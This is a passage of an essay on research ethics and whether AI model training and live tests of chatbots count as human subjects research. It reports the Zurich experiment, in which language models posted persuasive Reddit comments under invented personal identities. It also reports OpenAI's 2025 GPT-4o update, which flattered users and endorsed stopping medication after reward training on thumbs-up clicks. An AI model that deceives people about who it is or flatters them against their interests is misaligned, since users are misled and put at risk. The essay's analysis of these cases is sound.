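The federal rules did not apply to a company with no university partner, so Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, a Maryland colleague who specializes in health law, turned to a 2002 Maryland law. It requires anyone conducting research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, and it applies to "all research using a human subject" regardless of the limits on the regulations' own scope (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*). J. Joseph Curran, the Maryland Attorney General (2002), told the governor that the bill was meant to fill the gap left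 by the federal funding condition. He added that it kept the federal exemptions for certain kinds of low-risk research, but that an organization needed a reasonable process for deciding what was exempt and could not leave the decision to the investigators.

The same law lets anyone ask for the minutes of a review board. Grimmelmann requested them from Facebook and OkCupid. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not answer, which he took as an admission that neither had a board. In September 2014 he and Henry wrote to Douglas Gansler, then Maryland's attorney general, that both companies were "in blatant violation of Maryland law". According to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, Gansler promised to look into it, and a Facebook spokesman replied that the federal and Maryland requirements "do not apply to research conducted under these circumstances". Gansler left office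 a few months later and no court case followed, so it is unclear whether the argument would have worked.

The spokesman's reply is odd because it uses the word "research" while denying the legal consequences. One of Facebook's lawyers had done the same in correspondence, which Grimmelmann emphasized. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal* objected that his reading of the law would cover ordinary companies trying to improve their services, even through taste tests. Taste tests are a poor example, because federal regulations have long exempted most of them and Maryland kept the exemptions. The broader objection is stronger. Maryland also adopted the federal definition of research, so a company that tests two checkout pages and keeps the results to itself can say that it is not seeking generalizable knowledge.

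Maryland law therefore removes one obstacle to treating a privately funded training run as regulated research, but it does not change the definition of research. The attorney general also has limited power to enforce the law. The 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health* collection allows injunctions against unlawful research unless a federal agency has already decided that an investigation is not warranted.

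### Meyer's reply

Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, argues that the critics were worried about the wrong thing. Companies, lawmakers and doctors constantly introduce new products and policies, and outside a few areas such as drugs, they don't have to show beforehand that these are safe or effective. Meyer argues that a responsible innovator in this position should test continuously. She uses the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of being more suspicious of a company when it randomly assigns users to one of two versions than when it gives everybody one untested version.

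Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris had used the two companies to illustrate the point in an opinion piece quoted in Collins's *Please experiment on us* (2015). Facebook launched a new way to share emotional news, "with unknown effects on their moods", and OkCupid began by sending people on dates using an algorithm it had not tested. Neither company needed anyone's consent to launch. Meyer had also written a short defense of the Facebook study for *Nature* in 2014 with five other ethicists, and 28 more signed it. They feared that a harsh reaction would teach companies to stop publishing, and perhaps to stop testing.

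This is the same problem as with the Michigan checklist. But Meyer's argument works only if the company could acceptably have given either version to everyone. That seems true of two wordings for a reminder email, but it is not true of OkCupid's false scores, because lying to all users about their matches would be worse than lying to a few. Facebook's experiment is somewhere in between. The company had to rank posts somehow, but few people would have welcomed being told that it would hide their friends' happy posts.

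Her argument can also support demanding more of companies when they launch an untested product, a conclusion most of them would like less. If such a launch is as much of an experiment as a randomized test, raising the requirements for launches is one way to treat the two alike.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues later tested the illusion in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), which reports 16 studies with 5,873 people, most of them recruited online. Each person read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. Some read that everyone would get policy A, some that everyone would get policy B, and some that there would be an experiment assigning people to A or B. None of the descriptions mentioned consent.

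In the opening study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to reduce catheter infections with a safety checklist, much like the one in Michigan. The director either prints it on doctors' badges, puts it on posters, or runs an experiment to compare the two. On average, people rated the badge 3.93 for appropriateness, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The gap was about as wide among healthcare providers at Geisinger, a large American health system. Outside medicine it was smaller but appeared in six of seven scenarios. The table gives the share of people who rated each decision inappropriate.

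| Scenario (Meyer and colleagues) | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment comparing A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving car design | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plan enrollment | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Relieving extreme poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% |
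| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

Participants also explained their ratings, and the researchers sorted these comments for four of the studies. Among participants who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy, even though both scenarios involved imposing an untested policy on people without asking them.

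Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think that most of the gap comes from the way Meyer and colleagues compared the groups. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, a dessert containing either one is unacceptable to 30%, but a random choice between the two desserts is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments. They therefore compare ratings of the experiment with ratings of the option each person likes less. Each participant in the original studies had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the second figure, using new data from 99 people on how closely ratings of A and B go together. Across the seven scenarios in the table, the two averages were almost the same, at 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the policy each person liked less.

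The table fits their explanation. In six of the seven rows, the share objecting to the experiment is smaller than the sum of the shares objecting to each policy. In the seventh, poverty relief, it is larger by only 0.3 percentage points.

Dietvorst and colleagues' method does not explain away the gap in the two medical scenarios, where it was widest. They object instead to how the scenarios were written. They argue that only the experiment versions show a hospital director visibly withholding one of two life-saving reminders from some patients, and make a doctor choosing between blood pressure drugs appear not to know how to treat people. Meyer's team did not accept that their own analysis had a problem. In a 2020 follow-up, they had the same people rate both policies and the experiment, and again found people who objected to the experiment while approving of both policies.

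A 2023 replication did not settle whether experiment aversion generalizes. Mažar and two colleagues (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, repeated one of the original studies exactly and six more with changes. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that the exact repetition reproduced the effect perfectly. The other six differed from the originals in many ways. For instance, participants rated several hospitals on six measures each instead of one doctor's decision on one measure. Nobody can therefore tell which change made the effect fade, and it persisted on some measures.

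These studies suggest that people sometimes rate an experiment lower because it is an experiment, but not reliably, and mostly in medical scenarios. For the platform cases, I would give more weight to a passing remark by Dietvorst and colleagues that the Facebook and OkCupid experiments upset people because they included things people would object to even outside an experiment, such as lying about a match. That weakens Meyer's diagnosis. It also weakens an excuse for secrecy, because a company has less reason to fear telling users about a test if every version it tests is acceptable.

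### Facebook's internal review

Facebook first told critics that it already reviewed research "beyond routine product testing", using a panel drawn from 50 of its own experts. In October 2014 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced a stricter process. Proposals would get an enhanced review if they focused on particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or on deeply personal matters, such as emotions. Work with academics would get a further review. The panel would include senior researchers and people from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Schroepfer also promised training for new engineers and a public website for the company's research.

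Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, who worked on Facebook's process for reviewing research, described it in a 2016 law review article. A manager looked at each proposal first and could send it to a standing group of employees from several departments. The group asked what good the research would do, whether it could harm anyone, whether it was consistent with what people expected of Facebook, and what precautions would protect their information.

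In one respect this improved on the Common Rule, because review depended on how sensitive the subject was and not on whether anyone hoped to publish. A second emotional contagion study would have gone to the panel even if Facebook planned to keep the results private, provided that someone inside the company recognized it as research. But everyone on the panel worked for Facebook. Schroepfer did not promise to ask users for consent, to tell them afterwards, or to publish the panel's decisions, and outsiders could not appeal those decisions. Henry told an audience at Drexel University that month that social media companies should have to meet the long-standing standards for research on people.

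No such requirement followed. In 2022, when LinkedIn's experiments on its users became public, The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* complained that in the eight years since the Facebook case, nobody had created rules to close the gap. LinkedIn had varied its suggestions of new contacts for more than 20 million people over five years to learn whether close or distant acquaintances are more help in finding a job.

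University boards have also continued to accept reasoning like Cornell's, though some now put it in writing beforehand. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination across countries*, researchers used the testing tool of Meta, Facebook's parent company, to show different vaccination advertisements to randomly chosen users. The University of Texas at Austin's board found the study exempt, and the researchers did not ask for consent, because Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only totals.

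### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had run an undisclosed experiment there. Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025 the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. The forum's rules do not allow undisclosed AI comments.

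Some of the comments used invented personal histories. One account posed as a male victim of statutory rape, another as a trauma counselor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a separate model guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the commenting model adapted its argument to fit. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

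In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human comments. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers did not randomly assign the human comments, which were whatever other members had posted.

Unlike Facebook, the Zurich team had its project reviewed. In April 2024, a university ethics committee called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and obey the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team later moved on to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers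 decided not to publish. The university said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question without experimenting on members. It took existing posts from the forum, had its models write replies, and showed those to paid evaluators next to human replies, so no member encountered an AI posing as a rape victim. But OpenAI used the members' posts without asking them, and people make the same complaint about pretraining.

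### The ChatGPT update that passed its live tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. Some posted screenshots in which it praised plainly bad business ideas or supported a decision to stop taking medication. Such support could be dangerous for someone like Ines, who asks a chatbot about her epilepsy drugs. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

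OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. During training, a scoring system rewards the kinds of answers the company wants. OpenAI had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People tend to click thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the part of the scoring that limited sycophancy.

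Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results looked good. In a live test, a small number of users got the new model and seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

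This episode only partly supports Meyer's argument. As she would have predicted, the small test was much less dangerous than OpenAI's release of the update to everyone. But the test did not protect anyone, because it measured whether people liked the model, and flattery can make people like a model more. In 2012, Facebook had at least tried to measure a possible harm to its users. A review board might have asked OpenAI what result would count as bad. An engineer could have asked the same thing, and some of the testers seem to have come close to doing so.

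If OpenAI only wanted to know whether to release one product, none of this would have been research under the Common Rule, even for a company with federal grants. OpenAI then published what it had learned about reward signals, which other developers could use. HHS later advised that publishing the results of a quality improvement project does not by itself make the project research, and that advice probably applies here too.

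### A trial with consent

A month before the sycophantic update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study of whether chatbots affect people's emotional well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. A review board had approved the trial, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. They assigned people at random to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Before and after the trial, they asked participants about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

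The differences between the assigned groups were modest and depended on how much people used the chatbot. Voice seemed to help a little compared with text, but the advantage faded with heavy use. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot. Participants who spent the most time with it each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so this does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

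The trial shows that a company can run a randomized experiment on emotions and chatbots with people who have agreed to it. However, volunteers following a schedule are not typical users, and 981 people are too few to detect effects as small as those in Facebook's experiment. Perhaps for that reason, OpenAI also had software classify emotional cues in more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with no person reading them. The users in those conversations had accepted OpenAI's terms, but the consent given for the trial did not cover them. OpenAI therefore ran two studies of the same question in parallel, one with participants' consent and one closer to Facebook's approach.

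### What carries over to model training

The dispute over Facebook's experiment applies almost completely to live tests of chatbots, which are the same activity with a different product. Users usually do not know about these tests either. If anything, a chatbot test can affect users more deeply, because a chatbot replies to one person about that person's own problem, while the News Feed only rearranged what friends had already written.

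Unlike an experiment on users, pretraining on web text, including Ines's posts in the epilepsy forum, doesn't involve changing anything in her life or measuring her response. Any effects on her would come later, when people use the model, for example if it repeats her account of a seizure or someone asks it about her by name. Meyer's defense also depends on randomly assigned groups, which makes little sense here. She compares testing a policy on some people with imposing it untested on everyone. The alternatives to training on Ines's posts are to ask her first or to leave the posts out, and either would give her more say.

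Training on user conversations leaves the original conversation unchanged, so it involves no manipulation. But Facebook's claim about its Data Use Policy applies most directly to this activity, because a company relies on terms that people accepted in order to use a service. The question is whether accepting those terms amounts to agreeing to be studied or learned from. The company that trained on Ines's forum posts cannot make the same claim, since she never accepted any terms from it.

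Paid raters seem more like the volunteers in the MIT trial, but they lose income if they stop, and they seldom have the protection of a review board.

The OkCupid and Zurich experiments relied on deception, which is largely absent from training. People whose posts end up in a training set have usually been told nothing, which is a different complaint from being deceived. The platforms' interventions were also easier to undo. Facebook could restore an ordinary feed after a week, OkCupid could send people their true scores, and OpenAI could bring back the previous model within days. A company can leave Ines's posts out of its next model, but removing their influence from one it has already trained is much harder.

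The division of labor that let the Facebook study avoid review by Cornell's board is, if anything, more common in AI. One organization may collect the text, another employ the raters, and a third train the model, while academics study the result and see only totals. Each can say, as Cornell did, that its own staff never dealt with the people concerned.

The sycophantic update raises a difficulty that the 2014 cases did not, because the experiment was part of OpenAI's ordinary work. Facebook's experiment was separate from its ordinary work and had a start date, an end date and a hypothesis. OpenAI used users' clicks to train the model, tested the trained model on live users, and based the release decision on their reactions. A committee that reviewed only live tests would have become involved after the clicks had already shaped the model, while one that reviewed only training data would have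 found many thumbs-up clicks and probably no reason to worry about them.

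## Whether the reasons for research oversight apply to model training

An ethics committee would probably stop a psychologist from repeating Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks, but a television producer can restage them without asking a committee. Wilson and Hunter (2010) use this comparison in *Research Exceptionalism* to show how unusual the rules for research are. They reject the usual reasons for regulating research more strictly than equally risky activities, but defend some that people often overlook.

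The reasons for research oversight that matter most for AI are that subjects bear risk for the benefit of others, that nobody knows exactly how large the risk is, that the investigator knows far more than the subject, and that abuse damages trust in science. None of these depends on the wording of a regulation, so each can apply to a training run whether or not the law classifies it as research.

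### Risk for other people's benefit

A patient accepts the risk of an operation in the hope of getting better, while a healthy volunteer who takes an untested drug accepts risk mainly for the benefit of future patients. Wilson and Hunter add that volunteers have little control over the risk. They admit that people outside research, such as the neighbors of a chemical plant, can also bear risks for others' benefit with little control over them, but think this combination is typical enough of research to partly justify stricter rules.

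Coleman (2019), in *Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review*, turns this reason into a test. Prior review would be necessary when some people face more than minimal risk for the potential benefit of others, whether or not the activity is research. In the American rules, minimal risk means roughly the risks of daily life.

One reason for research oversight, that some people bear risks so that others can benefit, would apply to some live tests of AI models. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses experiments published in *Science* in which people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Half of them got a flattering chatbot. According to the study, flattery made people more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. In a company's live test, the users who happen to get the more flattering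 version bear that harm, and later users benefit from what the company learns. Tappin cautions that the harm depends on what people would have done otherwise, since some would have asked a friend who always takes their side.

The same reason applies to training on conversations, though the risk is different. Ines gets her answer about her medication whether or not the company trains on the chat. Training adds a chance that private details from the chat will surface, and she benefits from the better model only as much as any other user.

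In pretraining, Ines again bears a risk for the benefit of others, though for most people that risk is small. An issue brief by the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) defines memorization as a model producing a sequence of tokens that is the same as, or sufficiently similar to, one in its training data. Most forum posts are probably never reproduced this way, but Ines's account of a seizure is more likely to be, because twenty people quoted it.

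Raters take on risk too, since some read disturbing material all day, but they do it for money. Wertheimer, a political philosopher who worked in the bioethics department of the National Institutes of Health, observed that we pay people to accept risks all the time, as coal miners, loggers or pizza deliverers. Raters have a good claim to safe working conditions, but so do loggers, and logging isn't reviewed by ethics committees.

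### Unknown risks

Some writers use "risk" only for cases with known odds, such as a coin toss, and call cases with unknown odds "hazard". Researchers study something because they don't know its effects, so Wilson and Hunter expect research rules to deal mostly with hazard.

A company runs a live test for the same reason. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a Pew survey found that around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, and many users turn to them for emotional or mental health support. A change of tone that doesn't matter to someone drafting a letter could matter a great deal to someone in a crisis, and the company can't reliably tell these users apart beforehand. It can judge the danger to raters much better, because it chooses what they read.

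Pretraining involves enormous uncertainty, but mostly about how the finished model will affect everyone, not Ines in particular. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Linnet Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation on the public. Her examples include students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs citing cases that don't exist. She wants authorities to widen the definition of experimentation to cover data-driven testing, partly because people often cannot see that they are in an experiment.

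Teachers and judges suffer these harms whether or not anyone trained a model on their writing. So Taylor's argument supports checking before release what a model will do, but gives little reason to treat the people who wrote the training text as research subjects. Training on conversations is similar. When OpenAI trained on thumbs-up clicks and got a sycophantic model, the people who had clicked were at no more risk than anyone else who used the model.

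### Unequal knowledge

Wertheimer doubted most of the arguments for treating research as special. But according to a review of his book *Rethinking the Ethics of Clinical Research* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepted that research combines fragile trust, unequal information, confused subjects and participants who have rarely taken part before, which together make "at least a pragmatic case" for special treatment. Inexperience matters because people normally learn from experience. Someone who buys a bad used car finds out and warns their friends, but a first-time volunteer has no earlier study to compare this one with.

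By this measure Ines is worse off than the volunteer. She doesn't know that a company has used her forum posts, and she will probably never learn what difference it made. A researcher would normally deal with unequal knowledge by explaining the study before asking for consent, but the company has no contact with her.

An AI developer has contact with its chatbot users. An online summary, *Fast Company warns users to opt out of AI chatbots*, mentions a Stanford study of six AI developers, all of which train on user conversations by default. Users can change the setting, but those who don't know about the default have no reason to look for it. A company could easily reduce this inequality in knowledge by asking users plainly, the first time they open the app, whether it may train on their conversations.

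People in live tests also do not know they are being tested, and telling them everything beforehand might change how they behave and spoil the result. Psychologists face the same problem and often explain the study afterwards. Raters at least know that they are judging a machine's answers, though they may know little about the model or its uses.

### Trust in science

Ethics oversight also protects researchers. *Informed consent for MRI and fMRI research*, a study of Canadian consent documents, starts from the point that ethical failures can cause a severe backlash against scientists, universities and funders, and can delay new treatments. Everyone is worse off if enough people refuse to take part in trials.

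This reason for oversight, protecting science's reputation, applies poorly to companies. A person who is angry with Facebook may close their account but is unlikely to refuse a vaccine trial because of it. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes the Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz on the Zurich experiment on Reddit. She said that when tech companies face so much criticism for ignoring people's autonomy, it is "especially important for researchers to hold themselves to higher standards". Higher standards for researchers make sense if the aim is to protect science's reputation, but they don't protect the companies' users.

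However, the boundary between companies and science is less clear than it used to be. According to *Exploring Ethics*, a study of digital health companies, the private sector accounted for over 70% of American research and development spending in 2017, and companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet coauthor academic papers. When a company publishes findings from its users' chats in a journal, readers may reasonably judge science by how the company got those findings.

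Pretraining puts a different kind of trust at risk. If members of the epilepsy forum stop describing their seizures because they think their posts will be used to train a model, other patients lose a source of advice.

| Reason for protection | Pretraining on web text | Paid raters | Training on conversations | Live tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk for others' benefit | Holds weakly | Holds weakly | Holds | Holds |
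| Unknown risk | Holds weakly | Mostly fails | Holds weakly | Holds |
| Unequal knowledge | Holds | Holds weakly | Holds | Holds |
| Trust in science | Holds weakly | Mostly fails | Holds weakly | Holds if the company publishes |

The case for research oversight is weakest for raters, even though people in machine learning have argued at length about whether raters are research subjects. It is strongest for live tests, which people are least likely to have in mind when they ask whether training is research.

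Even a strong claim to protection doesn't settle whether a committee should provide it. Wilson and Hunter remark that driving needs fairly strict regulation but no ethics committees. They think research needs committees because its moral questions are complicated and differ from study to study. Live tests do differ in this way, since one might change the color of a button and another how a chatbot talks to suicidal users. Pretraining raises nearly the same questions about personal data each time, so a general rule, such as one on honoring requests to be left out of the training data, might provide most of the protection needed.

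### Critics of special treatment

Wertheimer used the term "research exceptionalism" for the belief that research needs moral principles we don't apply elsewhere. We don't insist on elaborate disclosure before a marriage. We also let people make binding commitments in exchange for benefits, so he asked why a research subject must always be free to withdraw. In general, he thought regulators should be very reluctant to stop consenting adults from making deals that benefit both sides.

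Sachs (2010), in *The exceptional ethics of the investigator-subject relationship*, makes a similar complaint about six rules that review boards enforce. Investigators must:

- design scientifically valid studies
- minimize risks to subjects
- avoid paying subjects to take risks
- avoid paying them too much
- give them access to effective treatments afterwards
- let them withdraw unconditionally

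Sachs argues that we would never consider imposing these rules on employers or volunteer organizers, though those relationships seem alike in every way that matters ethically.

A company that treated paid raters as research subjects under oversight rules might have to stop paying them extra to read violent material, which would leave them doing the same work for less pay. The right to withdraw would help them more, but only if they kept their income after withdrawing.

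Wertheimer's argument does much less to excuse pretraining, because it is about people who have agreed to something, and Ines made no deal with the company that collected her posts. He did suggest, controversially, that conscripting people into research might sometimes be permissible, as governments conscript soldiers. Pretraining looks more like conscription than like employment, but governments conscript under laws that a legislature passed for a public purpose, and a company that decides to crawl a forum has no such authority.

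Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and four colleagues went further and challenged the distinction between research and treatment itself, in a pair of articles in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2013. The six included Tom Beauchamp, a chief architect of the Belmont Report, and Peter Pronovost, who ran the Michigan checklist project. The group argued that good hospitals now systematically collect patient data and learn from it as part of ordinary care, so neither the methods nor the search for general knowledge reliably identifies research.

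They also denied that research is generally more dangerous than treatment. One of their examples is high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for breast cancer. About 40,000 women received it outside the clinical trial on weak evidence, without the protection of research rules that the 1,000 women in the trial had. The trial found that the treatment was no better than standard therapy and caused substantial harm.

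Kass, Faden and their colleagues therefore wanted oversight to depend on risk and burden in both research and practice. The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013) lists seven obligations in their framework. Six fall on clinicians, researchers, administrators and those who pay for care, and include giving each patient optimal care and avoiding burdens unrelated to that care. The seventh is for patients to help improve the health system. For low-risk trials that compare treatments in everyday care, the group proposed replacing review boards with oversight committees, which would decide whether a trial needed each patient's consent and tell the public about trials run without it.

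Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, add that placing the burden of oversight only on research tempts people to redesign projects so they don't look like research. Basing oversight on risk would remove much of that temptation for AI developers too, and would probably exempt most pretraining data.

But the proposal relies on a mutual obligation between patients and hospitals. Patients owe something to the health system because its staff owe them the best care they can give. A chatbot company has no such duty to Ines, so it can't reasonably claim that she has a duty to contribute her chats.

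### Replies in defense of the distinction

Jerry Menikoff, who then directed the federal Office for Human Research Protections, replied in *The Unbelievable Rightness of Being in Clinical Trials* (2013) that a patient's core protection is the requirement that everything done to them be in their best interests. Subjects in a randomized trial don't have this protection, so researchers must ask for their consent. He thought the proposal would remove the consent requirement from a significant range of trials. Other commentators in the same issue also feared that patients' duty to contribute would exempt too many studies from consent and review. An essay on Bioethics Today later raised a similar worry, that changing the Belmont Report's definition of research would mean some of what now counts as research no longer had to meet the same ethical standards.

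Menikoff's argument is awkward for AI companies, because their users don't have a patient's protection either. The usual answer, that customers know a shop wants their money and look after themselves, works better for a supermarket than for a chatbot that answers questions about epilepsy drugs in the tone of a kindly doctor. Someone who confides in that chatbot could easily mistake whose interests it serves.

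Oversight based on risk also depends on who judges the risk. In Facebook's 2014 review process, the company's own employees sorted proposals by sensitivity. A company under pressure to release a model will often think the risk is minimal. Whether a project counts as research is a crude test, but it is somewhat harder to dispute than a risk estimate. Coleman's proposal doesn't solve this problem for private companies, since he defends it at least for activities that federal agencies conduct or support, and extending it further would require new law.

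Reformers in medicine have also struggled to turn the idea into a procedure. *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* (2015) welcomes the two articles by Kass, Faden and colleagues but notes that they leave open how to begin. The 2018 literature review *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* found that only a minority of authors supported the plan to abandon existing review, while most wanted a faster version of the present system.

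### The case for calling training research

A university psychologist normally has to submit an experiment on ten people to a review board, while OpenAI can gather detailed personal conversations from more than 100 million people without such a review. Some critics add that OpenAI produces general knowledge, both in the model's parameters and in what its engineers learn about people.

The comparison is most convincing for live tests, where the company runs the same kind of experiment as the psychologist and may know much more about its subjects' private lives. It is hard to see why Ines should get less protection when a business tests her reactions.

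*Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper on health data, gives a practical version of the complaint. When a company trains a commercial model on patients' records, the patients' original authorization may not cover that use, and the project may escape oversight because somebody has classified it as product development. The paper's remedies include audit rights, withdrawal or deletion where feasible, checks after deployment, and a named person or body with the power to stop the project. A contract or statute could require all of these without classifying the training as research.

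This argument assumes that the psychologist's treatment is the right standard. If reviewing a ten-person study is pointless, the difference in treatment is still unfair, but the better remedy is to stop reviewing the psychologist. The argument also relies heavily on the number of people involved. A trivial test on a million people may need less scrutiny than a frightening one on ten. Scale still matters, though, because a one-in-100,000 chance of serious harm, which a committee might ignore in a small study, would mean about ten people harmed among a million. Finally, the Common Rule mostly applies to federally funded research, so a company that takes no federal money could call its work research and still have no review board.

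### The case against calling training research

The simplest objection to applying research oversight to model training is that a company trains a model to sell it, and whatever it learns about people is a by-product. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) makes a more careful version of this argument about raters. In the most common kind of project, workers label data that researchers then use to train a model, and what the researchers learn isn't about the workers, so the workers are best understood as extra labor for the researchers, not as their subjects.

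Commercial purpose alone is a poor reason to exempt model training from review. Drug companies also test pills in order to sell them, and their trials still need review. Pretraining, unlike a drug trial, involves no intervention, but live tests on users do, so they can't be exempted on that ground.

Research ethics is concerned with what a study does to its subjects, so the argument that any one person barely affects a model is beside the point. A volunteer in a vaccine trial of 40,000 people also barely affects the result, but still takes the whole risk of the injection. If Ines has written 100,000 tokens on the forum and the training set holds 10 trillion, her share is one part in 100 million, and the model would behave almost identically without her writing. The size of her share has some bearing on the chance that the model will repeat her words, though a distinctive passage that appears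 many times can be memorized however large the dataset is.

The best-supported objection is that ethics review works badly. *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) collects complaints from scholars who work mostly with interviews and observation. One researcher studying a computer games company was told to get written consent from about 250 workers, every delivery person and the baristas who served coffee when she went out with informants. When researchers sent an identical proposal to 18 committee chairs, the answers varied dramatically. Schrag, a historian, also argues that nobody has shown a pattern of serious abuse in the social sciences, so there is no basis for crediting committees with preventing it.

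Review also costs money. Wilson and Hunter cite a 2008 estimate that each application cost a British committee £800 to review and the researcher £850 to prepare. That would be negligible next to the cost of a frontier training run. For a company that runs 10,000 live tests a year, the total would be £16.5 million, and the delays might do more harm than the expense. Cost is therefore a good argument against sending every test to a committee, but a weak one against reviewing a few large training runs or the tests most likely to hurt somebody.

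Schrag's argument from the clean record is harder to apply to AI, because people who feel wronged by social scientists generally know whom to blame. He describes an anthropologist who published a book about an Irish village in 1979 and returned twenty years later to find the residents still angry with her. But if a model revealed something about Ines's health to an employer, she might never find out, and if she did, she would struggle to show which company had trained on her posts.

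Schrag also sees an alternative to committees. He told IRB Advisor, a newsletter for review boards, that professors teach their students the ethical duties in their disciplines' codes, and that universities have censured scholars who breach them. Few engineers who design live tests answer to a similar professional body, and the employer who would have to discipline them is usually the one who asked for the test.

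## Whether training is human subjects research under United States rules

A review board applying the Common Rule decides, in order, whether a project is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether an exemption applies, and whether the rule covers the organization's work at all. A project ruled out at any step needs no approval. AI companies rarely submit their training runs to a board, but anyone can apply the same steps to them, and the four activities are ruled out at different steps.

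### A systematic investigation

*Protection of Human Subjects*, as in force in June 2026 and published in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation, defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation". All four activities probably meet this part of the definition. An engineer who trains a model sets a target, chooses the data, measures the result and changes the method if the result is poor. A live test is a randomized comparison, which is a highly systematic form of investigation.

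Pretraining is the least obvious case. Developers usually test methods on small models and then use the best one in a single, very large run. A board that had accepted the small trials as systematic would have little reason to treat the large run differently, because the company also learns from it whether the method still works at full size. One could still argue that only the small trials are investigation and that the large run is manufacturing.

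Whether an activity is research depends on the definition, not on the company's labels. An activity that fits the definition is research even if it belongs to a program with some other name or purpose. OpenAI did not make ChatGPT research by calling it a "research preview", and Anthropic did not take its training runs outside the definition by listing its industry as prepackaged software.

### Generalizable knowledge

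The investigation must also be "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The regulation does not define the phrase, and UT Tyler's *Key Definitions*, a handout for researchers at a Texas university, leaves its meaning to individual review boards.

On a narrow reading, a company that trains a model is building a product, and what it learns along the way is incidental. ASRS, a professional society, similarly says that when hospitals and clinics apply an accepted practice and check whether it worked locally, they generally don't mean to inform practice elsewhere. A company could say the same about a live test used only to decide which of two versions to release.

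The most important official statement on the other side is *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) by SACHRP, the committee of outside experts that then advised the health secretary on research protections. Some developers had argued that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm is not designed to produce generalizable knowledge. The committee accepted this for algorithms that will only ever be applied to the original dataset. It compared building a tool for a broader community, or for data nobody has collected yet, to developing a diagnostic test, which always has to be built on a sample of the people it will later serve. It concluded that AI tools should get the same degree of regulatory oversight as such tests.

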